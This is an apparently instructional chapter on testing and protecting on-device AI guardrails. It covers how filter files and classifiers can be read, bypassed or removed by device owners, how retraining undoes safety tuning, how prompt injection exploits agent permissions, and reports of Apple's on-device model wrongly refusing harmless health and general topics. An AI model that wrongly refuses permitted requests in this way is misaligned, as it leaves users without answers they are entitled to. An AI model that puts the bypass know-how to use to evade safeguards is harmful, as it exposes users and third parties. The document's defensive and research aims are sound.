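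Running each prompt once may not be enough either. A developer testing iOS 26 found that the same prompt passed or failed apparently at random, and another reported the same in 2026 for song analysis on Apple's server model. If a filter blocks a prompt 30% of the time, one run has a 30% chance of catching the block, while five runs have an 83% chance.

Abdulkadir's experiment shows how a small test can mislead. It used 50 prompts of each kind, so the difference between a setting that let through 44% of requests for malicious software and one that let through 38% was only three prompts. Abdulkadir also compared 48 combinations of instructions and filter settings on the same prompts, so the best score is probably due partly to luck. An app maker who tunes a threshold should therefore choose it using one set of prompts and measure its errors on another.

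### Testing the whole feature

An app maker should run the test through the finished feature, as Apple recommends, with the real instructions, tools and output format. Testing the classifier alone would have missed several of the failures that developers reported. On Apple's *Foundation Models* forum, for example, the health prompts that the model refused on iOS 27 had all passed the guardrails. These refusals were not strictly wrong blocks, because the safety layer did not cause them, but the user still got no answer.

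The test should record what happened to each prompt and which layer was responsible. It should distinguish at least a useful answer, a guardrail error on the prompt, a guardrail error on the response, a refusal by the model, and a technical fault such as a missing file. Where the feature produces ordinary text, a person or another model has to read the responses to find refusals. The test should also check what the user sees in each case. If an app shows a blank screen after a wrong block, the app maker can fix that separate problem without waiting for Apple.

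For large tests, Apple suggests using another language model to grade the responses. The grader should be independent of the filter. Abdulkadir used the same classifier to block content and to judge the results, and warns that the filter and the measurements will then share any blind spot. If the classifier labels a kind of threat as harmless, the filter lets it through and the test counts it as a success.

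In the mild mode of the same experiment, the filter replaced every exchange that scored 0.5 or more with a standard refusal, but the classifier still counted about 90% of the jailbreak attempts as successful. This is probably because it scores the prompt and response together, so an alarming prompt can make even a polite refusal look harmful. A person would probably have noticed the problem after reading ten of those exchanges.

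Abdulkadir's measure for harmless prompts has a similar weakness. It counts how many of the final exchanges the classifier flags as harmful, which the study uses as a rough indication of excessive refusals. But the classifier will usually rate a refusal of a harmless prompt as harmless, so a system that refused everything could do very well on this measure while being useless. To find wrong blocks, the grader has to check whether the user got an answer.

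### Repeating the test after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested. In *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics*, a developer reported that an app for building dashboards from web articles worked well on iOS 26.3. After the next update, the model refused almost every topic, including "MIT Innovation", with an apology. Apple staff asked for the failing prompts and suggested describing the model's role more clearly in the instructions. Another developer saw the same change and switched the affected features to a different model. The hardening against deliberate evasion arrived in the same release, but there is no evidence that it caused the refusals.

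Around the time of iOS 26.5, a different app began to fail for existing users. After users complained, its developer wrote in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* that requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier now produced guardrail errors. In the second iOS 27 beta, the health app's summaries of users' glucose and menstrual data stopped working after months without trouble, although its developer had changed neither the code nor the prompts. Two separate features failed, so a mistake in one prompt is an unlikely explanation.

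The best way to investigate such a change is to run the same prompts on the old and new versions and look at the ones whose results differ. For example, the number of blocked prompts in a set of 1,000 harmless ones might rise only from 10 to 12, even though the new version fixed 8 of the old errors and introduced 10 others, all about diabetes. A developer of a journaling app made a simpler comparison by running the same app on iOS 26 and iOS 27 devices, and found that only iOS 27 refused legitimate prompts.

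A retest after an update should include the harmful prompts, even if the vendor promised only fewer wrong blocks. The vendor can achieve that by improving the classifier or by raising its threshold, and a user who stops seeing errors can't tell which it did. Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation now has separate articles on evaluating prompts and on managing different versions of them as the model changes. An app maker should run the full test on each beta, while it has time to adapt its prompts, change the app or report the problem.

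## Protecting filter files and checks from reading and alteration

Test results apply to a user's phone only if the phone runs the filter that the app maker tested. Integrity means that the check runs unaltered and the app acts on its result. Secrecy, a separate goal, means that people can't read the blocklist or copy the classifier's weights.

A filter can be protected from reading but not from alteration, or the reverse. Protection from alteration matters more for most filters, because a secret blocklist has no effect if the app has stopped checking it, while a public one still blocks the terms on it, even though people can look for gaps.

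### Encrypting the stored files

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since 2020, Apple has let developers encrypt classifiers that run in Core ML, its machine-learning framework. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) describes the process. Apple's servers generate a key and send a copy to the developer, whose software encrypts the model. The model stays encrypted during download and in the phone's storage. When the app first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely on the phone. Core ML decrypts the model into working memory, and the app needs no network connection to load it again. Apple's current developer documentation for the feature is *Encrypting a Model in Your App*.

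Encrypting the filter file protects the classifier from people who have only the file, such as a competitor who downloads the app to copy the weights. It can't keep the classifier secret indefinitely from an owner with full control of the phone, because the phone must hold the encrypted file, the key and the decryption software to apply the filter offline. Together, these are enough to read the filter.

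A vendor can make the filter harder to read by hiding the key more carefully or changing it with every release. Keeping the key on a server would be safer, but then the filter wouldn't work offline. Even if the key is perfectly hidden, a decrypted copy of the filter is in memory while the phone is using it. Apple says in its talk that the decrypted model exists only in memory, which helps protect against someone who steals the file but much less against the phone's owner. The publication of Apple's encrypted lists in 2025 illustrates this limit.

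Secrecy is still worth some effort, since a person with a copy of a classifier can study it privately. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found that an attacker could recover the image classifier in SafetyCore, Android's service for detecting sensitive pictures, and make its results unreliable. They tested SafetyCore version 1.0.757930370 on a Google Pixel 6 with Android 15, so the finding may not hold for later versions. The finding is also weak evidence about text classifiers.

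Encrypting a filter creates a new way for it to fail. If a user first opens the app without an internet connection, the phone can't fetch the decryption key and the classifier won't load. If the app generates text anyway, it does so without a guardrail classifier, so the app maker should keep the generative model switched off until the classifier has loaded.

### Signing code and data

A digital signature lets a device check that a file came from a particular signer and hasn't changed since. The signer uses a private key to sign a hash, which is a short number computed from the file's contents. The device checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures. The device therefore needs no secret to verify a file, so a file's integrity is easier to protect than its secrecy on a phone that the vendor doesn't control.

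An owner who can alter the software that checks signatures can make it accept anything. Phone makers address this with a chain of trust, in which each startup stage verifies the next before running it. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, the chain extends to apps. An iPhone runs only executable code signed with an Apple-issued certificate, and Apple verifies the real-world identity of each registered developer. When an app starts, the system also checks that any code libraries the app uses came from Apple or the app's own developer.

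These checks make it hard for a stranger to insert a fake safety library into someone else's app. They don't show that the filter works well or that the app uses it. A developer can remove the filter and sign the new version, and the signature will still be valid.

Code signing also leaves a gap for filters because the system checks code before running it, while a blocklist or a file of weights is data. An app maker who sends new blocklists between app updates should therefore sign those files too, and have the app verify the signature before using them. The signed file should include a version number. Otherwise someone could substitute an old blocklist, which would still have a valid signature but lack the latest terms.

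Macs give their owners more freedom. Jamf's *What's New in macOS Big Sur Security* notes that Macs with Apple's own chips require a signature on all executable code except scripts, but the signature can be generated on the Mac itself. Such a signature can reveal later changes to a program, but it doesn't prove that Apple or the app maker approved the program.

### Sealing the system volume

Filter files that ship inside the operating system can have stronger protection. Apple's *Signed system volume security* describes a seal that covers every byte of the system volume, the part of storage that holds the operating system. Apple introduced the seal in macOS 11 and added it to iOS in version 15.

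The seal is built from hashes. The system stores a hash of each piece of data, then a hash of each group of those hashes, and so on up to a single hash, which Apple signs. Changing one letter of a blocklist on the system volume changes the hash of that piece of data and every hash above it, including the one Apple signed. The device checks the seal at startup and won't start the operating system normally if the seal doesn't match. It also checks each piece of data when reading it, and doesn't pass on any that has changed.

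This protects the files' integrity but does not keep them secret. Apple says the Mac's system volume no longer needs encryption because the seal exposes any alteration. According to *Apple Silicon Platform Security* by Asahi Linux, a project that runs Linux on Macs, Apple signs and hashes all the system files on these machines but encrypts only some critical firmware.

iPhone users can't turn the seal off in settings. Mac owners can, but only after choosing a lower security mode and only while FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, is off. The same blocklist may therefore be much harder to change on an iPhone than on a Mac, and an app maker who supports both should judge the protection by the weaker of the two.

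Even on a phone, the seal covers only what is on the system volume. It didn't cover models that developers sent out through Apple's 2020 deployment service, because those went into the app's own storage. A filter on the system volume changes only when the operating system does, which is too slow for something like Apple's overrides list. One compromise is to seal a basic blocklist with the operating system and accept separately signed additions between updates. If an addition is missing or has a bad signature, the device still has the basic list.

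Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, observed no runtime integrity check on the files of Apple's local models. They had jailbroken their test device, a virtual one running iOS 26.1, to remove Apple's usual restrictions. The only control they observed was the sealed volume, which a restart restored. They did not test Apple's guardrails, which may have their own checks.

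An app can compare a classifier's hash with the expected value each time it loads the classifier. This catches damaged files and clumsy alterations. It won't stop someone who can change the code that makes the comparison.

### Separating apps from each other

Most people who install a safety filter, or give a phone to a child, want the filter to work, so a malicious app may be a bigger threat to it than the owner. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that each third-party app runs in a sandbox, which stops it from reading other apps' files or changing the device. An app can reach information outside its sandbox only through operating system services, and its permissions are part of its signature, so it can't grant itself more. A malicious game therefore can't edit a diary app's blocklist.

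The sandbox surrounds a whole app, so it doesn't protect a filter from the app that contains it. A filter inside a system service is harder for an app maker to skip, because the service can check the text before the app receives anything, as Android's AICore does. The sandbox also doesn't stop indirect prompt injection, which can work without touching the filter's files.

Separation also depends on the operating system having no serious flaws. Apple places code at random addresses in memory, which makes many flaws harder to exploit, especially on many devices at once. But an attacker who takes control of the operating system can bypass the boundaries it enforces.

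### Keeping keys in isolated hardware

Many phones have a protected area that ordinary software can't read, even if an attacker controls the main operating system. Apple's version, the Secure Enclave, can create a cryptographic key and sign data with it without releasing the key. This protects small secrets well, but a classifier is much larger than a key and has to process text quickly.

Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model* shows how a phone maker can combine the two. When an app wants to use an encrypted model, a Samsung service checks the app's name, version and developer key against a policy file. The service then requests the decryption key from a small program in the protected area, which derives it from another key that only that program can use. The service decrypts the model with the returned key and passes the model to the chips that will run it.

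This keeps other apps from using the model and protects the original key. But both the decryption key and the decrypted model leave the protected area, so keeping the model secret also depends on the service. Samsung probably accepts this because most developers care more about running the model on the phone's faster chips than about hiding its weights completely.

A phone could instead run the whole classifier inside the protected area. That would be more practical for a 15-million-parameter encoder than for a generative classifier with a billion parameters or more. It would hide the weights better, but the protected area would still send a label such as "blocked" to an ordinary app, and someone who controlled that app could make it ignore the label.

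To enforce the label, the protected area would have to control something the app needs. For example, it could withhold the generative model's reply until the classifier approved it. But the generative model would then also have to run inside the protected area, or the owner could read the reply before the check. Protecting a model of several billion parameters this way takes far more work than protecting a key.

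### Proving to a server which app is running

Attestation gives another computer cryptographic evidence of which software a device is running. Apple's version for apps is App Attest. *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes the main threat as modified copies of an app that send valid-looking requests, such as falsified quiz answers, to the developer's server.

The app first has the Secure Enclave create a cryptographic key and asks Apple to certify it. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* explains that the server sends the app a challenge, which the app must include in its evidence. If the challenge is different each time, an attacker can't reuse old evidence. Once the server has verified the evidence, it stores the public key and uses it to check signatures on later requests. Each signature comes with a counter, which helps the server spot a repeated request.

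Suppose an app screens image requests on the phone and sends the approved ones to a server, which generates the images. Someone could alter a copy of the app to skip the screening. With App Attest, the server can refuse requests from the altered copy. But App Attest provides evidence only about the app, so the server's operator must infer that the filter ran from the fact that the genuine app always runs it. Even if the filter ran, it may have missed something harmful in the request.

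Apple added support for App Attest in macOS 27, although it still doesn't work in every kind of app extension. Apple advises developers to assess the risk before blocking anyone whose device fails the check. Its *Assessing fraud risk* acknowledges that developers can't detect fraud with certainty. Apple can give the developer an approximate count of the keys an app has certified on one device over about 30 days. Reinstalling an app a few times might produce a few keys, but hundreds would suggest someone is using a compromised device to certify altered copies for other people.

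Attestation works only if a server can withhold something the app needs. An app that summarizes messages entirely offline has no server to send the evidence to. Checking the evidence on the same phone wouldn't help, because an owner with full control of the phone could change the result.

### A list that a phone could use but not read

In August 2021 Apple proposed a way around the central weakness of encrypted lists. The system was meant to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage service. The phone would do part of the comparison, but the phone's owner could not read the list or find out whether a photo had matched.

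The design relied on NeuralHash, a program that turns a picture into a number. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains that slightly cropping or resizing a picture, or converting it to black and white, leaves the number the same. Apple (2021) set out the steps in more detail in a review of possible threats to the system:

1. Child safety organizations supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple keeps only the hashes that organizations in at least two separate jurisdictions have submitted independently.
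2. Apple blinds these hashes, which means transforming them with a secret number that stays on its servers. It includes the blinded list in the signed operating system.
3. When someone uploads a photo, the phone computes its NeuralHash and uses the blinded list to create an encrypted "safety voucher", which goes to Apple with the photo.
4. Apple's servers try to remove the voucher's outer layer of encryption. This works if the photo matches the list.
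5. Each matching voucher contains one share of the key to the inner layer. Apple can reconstruct the key only if the account has more than a set number of matches, initially 30.
6. Apple can then see a low-resolution version of each matching photo. Its servers compare these versions with the known images using a second, independent hash, and human reviewers look at them before closing the account and reporting it.

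The blinding in step 2 relies on elliptic curves, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the protocol. A function H turns each image hash into a point on the curve. Apple chooses a secret number α and stores the point αH(x) for each listed hash x. It also publishes L = αG, where G is a standard point.

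For a photo with hash y, the phone looks up the point P stored where y would be if it were on the list. It then picks two random numbers, β and γ, and computes two new points:

Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone encrypts the outer layer of the voucher with a key made from S and sends Q to Apple. If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(y), so S equals α(βH(y) + γG), which is αQ. Apple knows α, so it can compute S and remove the outer layer. If the photo isn't on the list, αQ is a different point and the decryption fails. The phone does the same calculation either way and never holds α, so its owner can't tell whether the photo is on the list. Pinkas (2021), in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, confirmed the security proofs and concluded that recovering the list would require breaking a form of cryptography that is considered secure.

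The threshold in step 5 uses secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a secret hidden in a line stays hidden until somebody has two points on it. A more complicated curve can require 31 points instead of 2. To prevent Apple from counting matches below the threshold, phones would also send synthetic vouchers that looked like matches but contained no usable share.

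This hides the list better than ordinary encryption because the phone lacks both the secret number and the result of the comparison. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that an owner who could see whether a photo matched could feed in test images and gradually learn what was on the list. A local filter can't prevent such probing, because the phone must have the result to block anything.

The protocol protected secrecy much more than integrity. Its designers did not require correct results from a phone whose owner had altered its software, because such an owner could always keep some photos out of the system. Anyone could also avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos. These gaps were acceptable in a system meant to find images stored on Apple's servers, but they would be serious weaknesses in a filter meant to control what the phone displays.

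### The objections and Apple's withdrawal

Critics mostly objected to what else the system could search for. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, pointed out that Apple described the system as a scan for abuse images, but "from the perspective of the system they're just images". A government might therefore demand that Apple add political pictures. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reports that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were concerned about mass surveillance. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) also found serious implications for privacy. The blinding made the worry about other images harder to settle because it hid the list from everyone, including people who wanted to check it for misuse.

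Apple replied that one government acting alone couldn't add an image, because its hash had to come from organizations in two jurisdictions. Apple would ship the same list to everyone and publish a hash of it, so users could verify the copy on their phones. Outside auditors could confirm that Apple had added nothing to the organizations' hashes. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add images of anything other than child abuse, and said its reviewers would report only child abuse images.

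These safeguards were substantial, especially the published hash, which would have made it difficult to give one person a different list. But a matching hash proves only that two lists are identical, and Apple could not inspect the original images. If two organizations submitted a political picture, the system would search for it, and only the reviewers could prevent a match from being reported. Apple's promise about those reviewers was a policy, which a government could pressure it to change.

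Another concern was that NeuralHash might wrongly match innocent photos. Caudill (2021) complained that Apple had published very little about how NeuralHash worked. Three days later Apple reported that, in tests, it had wrongly matched 3 of 100 million ordinary photographs and none of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. The second test is too small to show much, since its result is compatible with an error rate of up to 6 in a million.

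Apple assumed a false-match rate of 1 in a million when it chose the threshold, and called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude. The assumed rate is about 33 times the measured rate, which is still a generous margin. At 1 in a million, a person with 5 million photos would have 5 false matches on average. If those errors are independent, the chance of more than 30 is about 1 in 220 trillion, far below Apple's limit of 1 in a trillion. However, similar photos of the same scene might not produce independent errors, and the calculation doesn't cover pictures deliberately altered to match. Apple's defense against altered pictures was the second hash in step 6, which would run on Apple's servers so that outsiders couldn't take a copy to study.

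Apple never launched the system. *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* noted on September 4, 2021 that Apple had postponed it, and by the end of August 2023 Apple had explained why it abandoned the plan.

### Why the same approach doesn't suit text

Apple's protocol can test only whether two numbers are equal. It could recognize a cropped photo because NeuralHash gave the cropped and original versions the same number. Caudill contrasts this with PhotoDNA, an older system that makes private matching harder because it gives altered copies similar numbers instead of identical ones.

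Harmful text is rarely a copy of earlier text. "I know where your kids go to school" and "Shame if something happened on the walk home" could both be threats, although they share almost no words. The first could also be an innocent remark from a neighbor. For the protocol to work, a developer would need a function that assigned one number to every threat and other numbers to harmless sentences. That function would be a classifier, and it would have to run on the phone before the blinding began, so the phone's owner could study it like any other local classifier.

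The approach might suit text that people pass on unchanged, such as a known scam message. Even then it could only report the message to a server, because whether it matched would be hidden from the phone. Apple's design also required more than 30 matches before anyone looked at an account, whereas a chatbot guardrail has to act on the first harmful reply, ideally before the user reads it.

Apple's other proposal in the same 2021 document used an ordinary classifier to warn children about sexually explicit pictures in Messages, including ones that no organization had seen. Apple put the classifier in the signed operating system and did not update it separately. It did not try to hide the classifier's results from the phone, which needed them to decide when to show a warning.

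## Deciding which limits must be enforced elsewhere

An owner with full control of a device can remove even a well-protected local check, so an app maker should ask what would happen if someone did. A local check is probably enough if the result would be a few adults seeing ruder text. But if someone could make a fake nude picture of a classmate, the app maker needs a limit that doesn't depend on the device.

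The main options are to run the risky function on a server, leave the ability out of the model, restrict what the model can do, or rely on licenses and the law.

### Running the risky function on a server

To enforce a limit on the server, the restricted function has to run there along with the check. If an app sends a prompt to a server for checking but generates the picture on the phone, the phone's owner can modify the app to ignore the result. Running the image model on the server prevents this, because the phone receives the picture only after the prompt and the finished image have passed the server's checks.

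Apple's 2026 image generator, Image Playground, sends the user's description to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run Apple's larger models, according to the privacy notice *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*. Apple says it uses these servers because some tasks need more computing power than a device has, so this isn't evidence that it moved image generation there for safety. But running the model on a server keeps its weights off the phone, so the phone's owner can't run it without whatever checks Apple applies.

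A feature whose limit is enforced on a server stops working offline. The app can't switch to a local image model when it loses its connection, because the limit would then apply only to people who are online. Someone also has to pay for the servers. On Apple's platform, the app maker must make this choice deliberately, because an app has to select the server model itself (Simon, 2026, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*).

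Users also lose some privacy, because their words leave the device. Apple says that Private Cloud Compute uses a request only to produce the result and doesn't keep it or make it accessible to Apple. Users can export a log of the requests their device has sent there. This protects privacy much better than a server that keeps everything, but it won't satisfy a workplace whose rules forbid sending data to outside servers.

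A server can do most of its checking without keeping user data. It can hold the prompt and the picture in memory, run a classifier on each, and delete both after it replies. It can also count the requests it blocks in each category, which would reveal a sudden rise in attempts without showing who made them. Apple says it may collect the approximate size of a request, the feature used and the time taken, none of it linked to the user's account.

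Deleting the data makes mistakes harder to investigate. If the server wrongly blocks a picture of a statue, nobody at the company can look at it afterward unless the user chooses to report it. The server also can't detect that one person has tried 50 wordings of the same request.

A vendor could limit repeated attempts without identifying anyone by giving each device ten anonymous credentials a day. The server signs them so that it can recognize a valid credential but not the device it came from. Each request uses one credential, and the server issues a replacement only if the request passes. Against a filter with a 5% miss rate, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 92% for 50 attempts. Someone with several devices would get more attempts, and someone whose harmless requests kept failing would be locked out until the next day.

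For simple pictures, the server may not need to see the request. When Apple suggests images and Genmoji based on common phrases people type, the phone can fetch a ready-made picture using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides the query and the result from the server. A company that built such a library could check every picture before adding it. Users would have fewer pictures to choose from but would give up no privacy.

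### Leaving the ability out of the model

Removing a filter can't give someone access to an ability the model never learned. A developer can try to keep a model from learning about a subject by removing material on it from the training data. An app maker that uses Apple's or Google's built-in model can't filter that model's training data, but one that ships its own model can choose one trained this way.

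O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack certain biological knowledge, a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. A blocklist flagged documents that contained at least two listed terms, about 8.4% of those in the main stage of training. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder filter used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents it judged harmless, which cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

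It was hard to measure what the filtered models didn't know, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where guessing would be expected to score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version that didn't show the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no observed loss on unrelated subjects.

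The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models made safe after training. Ordinary retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't teach the filtered models the missing subject, but it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training. A company that adapts a model for its own app could therefore weaken that safeguard by accident.

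Data filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could find it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks data curation among the most durable defenses but warns of the same gap when a model has search or other tools, as many phone assistants do. Someone who can find the passage can usually read it without the assistant, which makes the gap less alarming. Adding another safeguard after training made the filtered models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text.

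Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, and that abusive behavior doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model can assemble a threat from ordinary words, so removing threats from its training data won't replace a guardrail classifier. Other harmful abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems.

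In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) examined how filtering one subject out of training data affects neighboring subjects. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, not far below the size of Apple's smaller on-device model. They hid individual medical words and phrases rather than removing whole documents. The largest model then scored close to chance on two medical exams, with a slight loss in biology and none in more distant subjects. Its performance on medical text was about what an unfiltered model would reach with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents was much less effective, leaving performance equivalent to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computation.

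A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still answer questions about it. Rathi and Radford's models, trained on data with medical text filtered out, sometimes answered health questions with nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. On a phone, that could be more dangerous than a competent answer, so the developer also has to train the model to refuse. When only individual medical words had been filtered out, the models learned to refuse health questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Models trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

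Researchers disagree about how long the ignorance lasts, partly because they measure it differently. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also used medicine, describes a way to strengthen filtering by repeatedly adjusting the model during training so that it gets worse at predicting the removed text. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

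Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reported less hopeful results for specialized biological models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Filtering selectively reduced the targeted ability, but a modest amount of retraining restored it. For image generators, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that current methods of removing pictures of children from training data give limited protection when the weights are secret and none when they are public, and that these methods make the model less general.

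O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, and expect that an attacker would find it harder to obtain good data. Data filtering is therefore a good way to keep specialist knowledge from casual users, and from people who can remove a filter but can't retrain a model. A company shouldn't rely on it to stop a skilled owner who has the weights and suitable data.

### Restricting what a bad output can do

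When the danger comes from an action, an app maker can restrict the action instead of trying to recognize every harmful instruction. Permissions determine which data and functions the model can use. If the app gives the model no function for attaching files, a malicious email can't make the model attach one, even if the classifier fails to flag the email.

The best permissions to remove are the ones that make up Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that summarizes web pages needs to read untrusted text, but it rarely needs the user's messages or a way to send anything. If it does need all three, the app can avoid allowing them all at once. For example, it could block sending after the model has read a web page, until the user starts a new task.

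Ordinary program code should enforce these rules, because the model may fail to follow an instruction in the prompt. Broad limits, such as which folders an app can open, are better enforced by the operating system than by the app, so that the app can't exceed them by mistake.

Confirmation lets the user stop an action that the permissions allow. The app should build the confirmation from the action itself, showing the actual recipient, the full message and any attachments. If the model writes a summary instead, an outsider who has misled the model may also control what the user sees. The approval should cover only that exact action, so changing the recipient requires a new approval.

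Asking too often makes confirmation less useful. If an agent sends 30 messages a day and asks about each one, its user will soon tap "Send" without reading. If the app asks only about new recipients, attachments, and messages written after the agent read outside text, the user might see three requests a day and read them. A classifier like MobileGrail could help pick out other actions that need approval. Even so, some harmful messages to familiar recipients will go out without confirmation.

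These limits help a user who wants protection from outsiders or from the model's mistakes. They do little against a user who wants to harass people, because that person will approve every message. The messaging service has to address that harassment, for example by limiting how many strangers one account can contact. It can enforce such a limit on its own servers, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

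### Apple's license and US law on breaking digital locks

Legal rules let somebody take action after a violation but don't prevent it. Simon reports that Apple's license bars decompiling, disassembling and reverse engineering its software. The license binds the people who accept it, including device owners and researchers, regardless of how well the filter works.

It may deter careful people more than reckless ones. Simon studied Apple's larger on-device model without opening any model files, measuring only what could be observed from outside, such as memory and power use. Someone willing to publish Apple's blocklists anonymously has less reason to be that careful.

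US law also restricts people who never accepted a license. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* explains that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally forbids bypassing technical measures that prevent unauthorized access to copyrighted works, including software. The rule depends on whether a measure such as encryption controls access to the filter, regardless of how accurate the filter is. A company that encrypts its classifier may therefore gain some legal protection as well as technical protection.

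The Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses, and the current exemptions last three years (Federal Register, 2024). In the 2024 proceeding, researchers asked for an exemption to study whether AI systems are trustworthy. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, this would have included research on biased and sexually explicit outputs. The NTIA, a US government agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported enabling such research. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice.

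The Copyright Office's refusal to grant an exemption for AI security research was less hostile to researchers than it looks. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the office thought the obstacles came from companies' terms of service and safety guidelines, which an exemption wouldn't change. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the office's clarification that common AI research techniques don't by themselves violate the law.

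That reasoning concerned online platforms, where researchers mostly type prompts and read the replies. It should also reassure someone who does the same on a phone. But decrypting a filter file means getting past a technical lock, so the clarification may not help a researcher who wants to do that. A separate exemption covers good-faith research into security flaws, but it's unclear whether a filter's failure to catch an insult counts as one. The 2024 exemptions expire in October 2027, and researchers can ask again in the next proceeding. Anyone planning such work should first check whether that proceeding has opened and get legal advice.

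### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Since December 2, 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets different rules for providers, which put a system on the market, and deployers, which use one.

A provider may not offer a system intended to make this material. It also may not offer a general-purpose system that foreseeably and repeatedly makes it without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making this material, so accidental output doesn't count. The EU's AI Act, which this regulation amends, excludes purely personal use from its definition of a deployer. A private individual may therefore fall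 outside the ban, although national criminal law can still apply.

A provider can rely partly on a local filter to comply with the regulation. The regulation's examples of safeguards include content filters, data cleaning, refusal training, usage restrictions and abuse detection. The safeguards must account for foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. A filter would probably be inadequate if users could bypass it by slightly rewording a request, but it might be acceptable if only a skilled device owner could disable it.

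The hard case is a filter that takes skill to disable until somebody publishes a one-tap tool for doing so. The tool may change the software significantly even though using it takes little effort. The regulation requires providers, including those that release open-source systems, to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, as far as is reasonable given how they released the system. A provider that can't recall downloaded copies has fewer ways to respond than one running a server. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the European Commission will take comments on its draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so the boundary may become clearer.

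National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission also used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. An app store can remove an app across the EU regardless of how well the app's local filter works, but it can't do much about models that people download elsewhere.

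| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it depend on a local filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's software license | People who accept it, including device owners and researchers | No |
| Apple's terms for app makers | Developers who use its framework | Partly; they require reasonable guardrails |
| US law on breaking digital locks | Anyone subject to US law | No, but it depends on a technical lock |
| EU ban, for providers | Companies that put the system on the EU market | Partly; a filter can be one of the safeguards |
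| EU ban, for deployers | Those who use the system for the banned purpose, apart from purely personal use | No |

### One app with three features

A company adding a writing assistant, an image generator and a message-sending agent to its phone app has to decide for each one whether a removable filter is enough.

An on-device filter is probably enough for the writing assistant. The worst likely result of removing it is a hateful or threatening message, which the owner could have typed unaided or produced with a free model. Moving the feature to a server would prevent very little harm and would send everyone's drafts off their phones. The company therefore keeps the model and the filter on the device and accepts that some owners will get around the filter. If it ships its own model, it can also choose one whose developer removed dangerous specialist knowledge from the training data. The EU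 ban doesn't affect this decision because it doesn't cover ordinary text.

The image generator is different, because a single fake nude can do lasting harm to someone who never agreed to use the app. The company runs the model on a server, which checks the description, any uploaded photo and the finished picture, then deletes them all. People without a connection can use a small set of stickers that the company has already checked and stored on the phone. Running the model on a server won't stop someone from downloading an unfiltered one, but it keeps the company's app from being the easiest way to make fake nudes and lets the company correct its safeguards quickly, as the EU ban requires.

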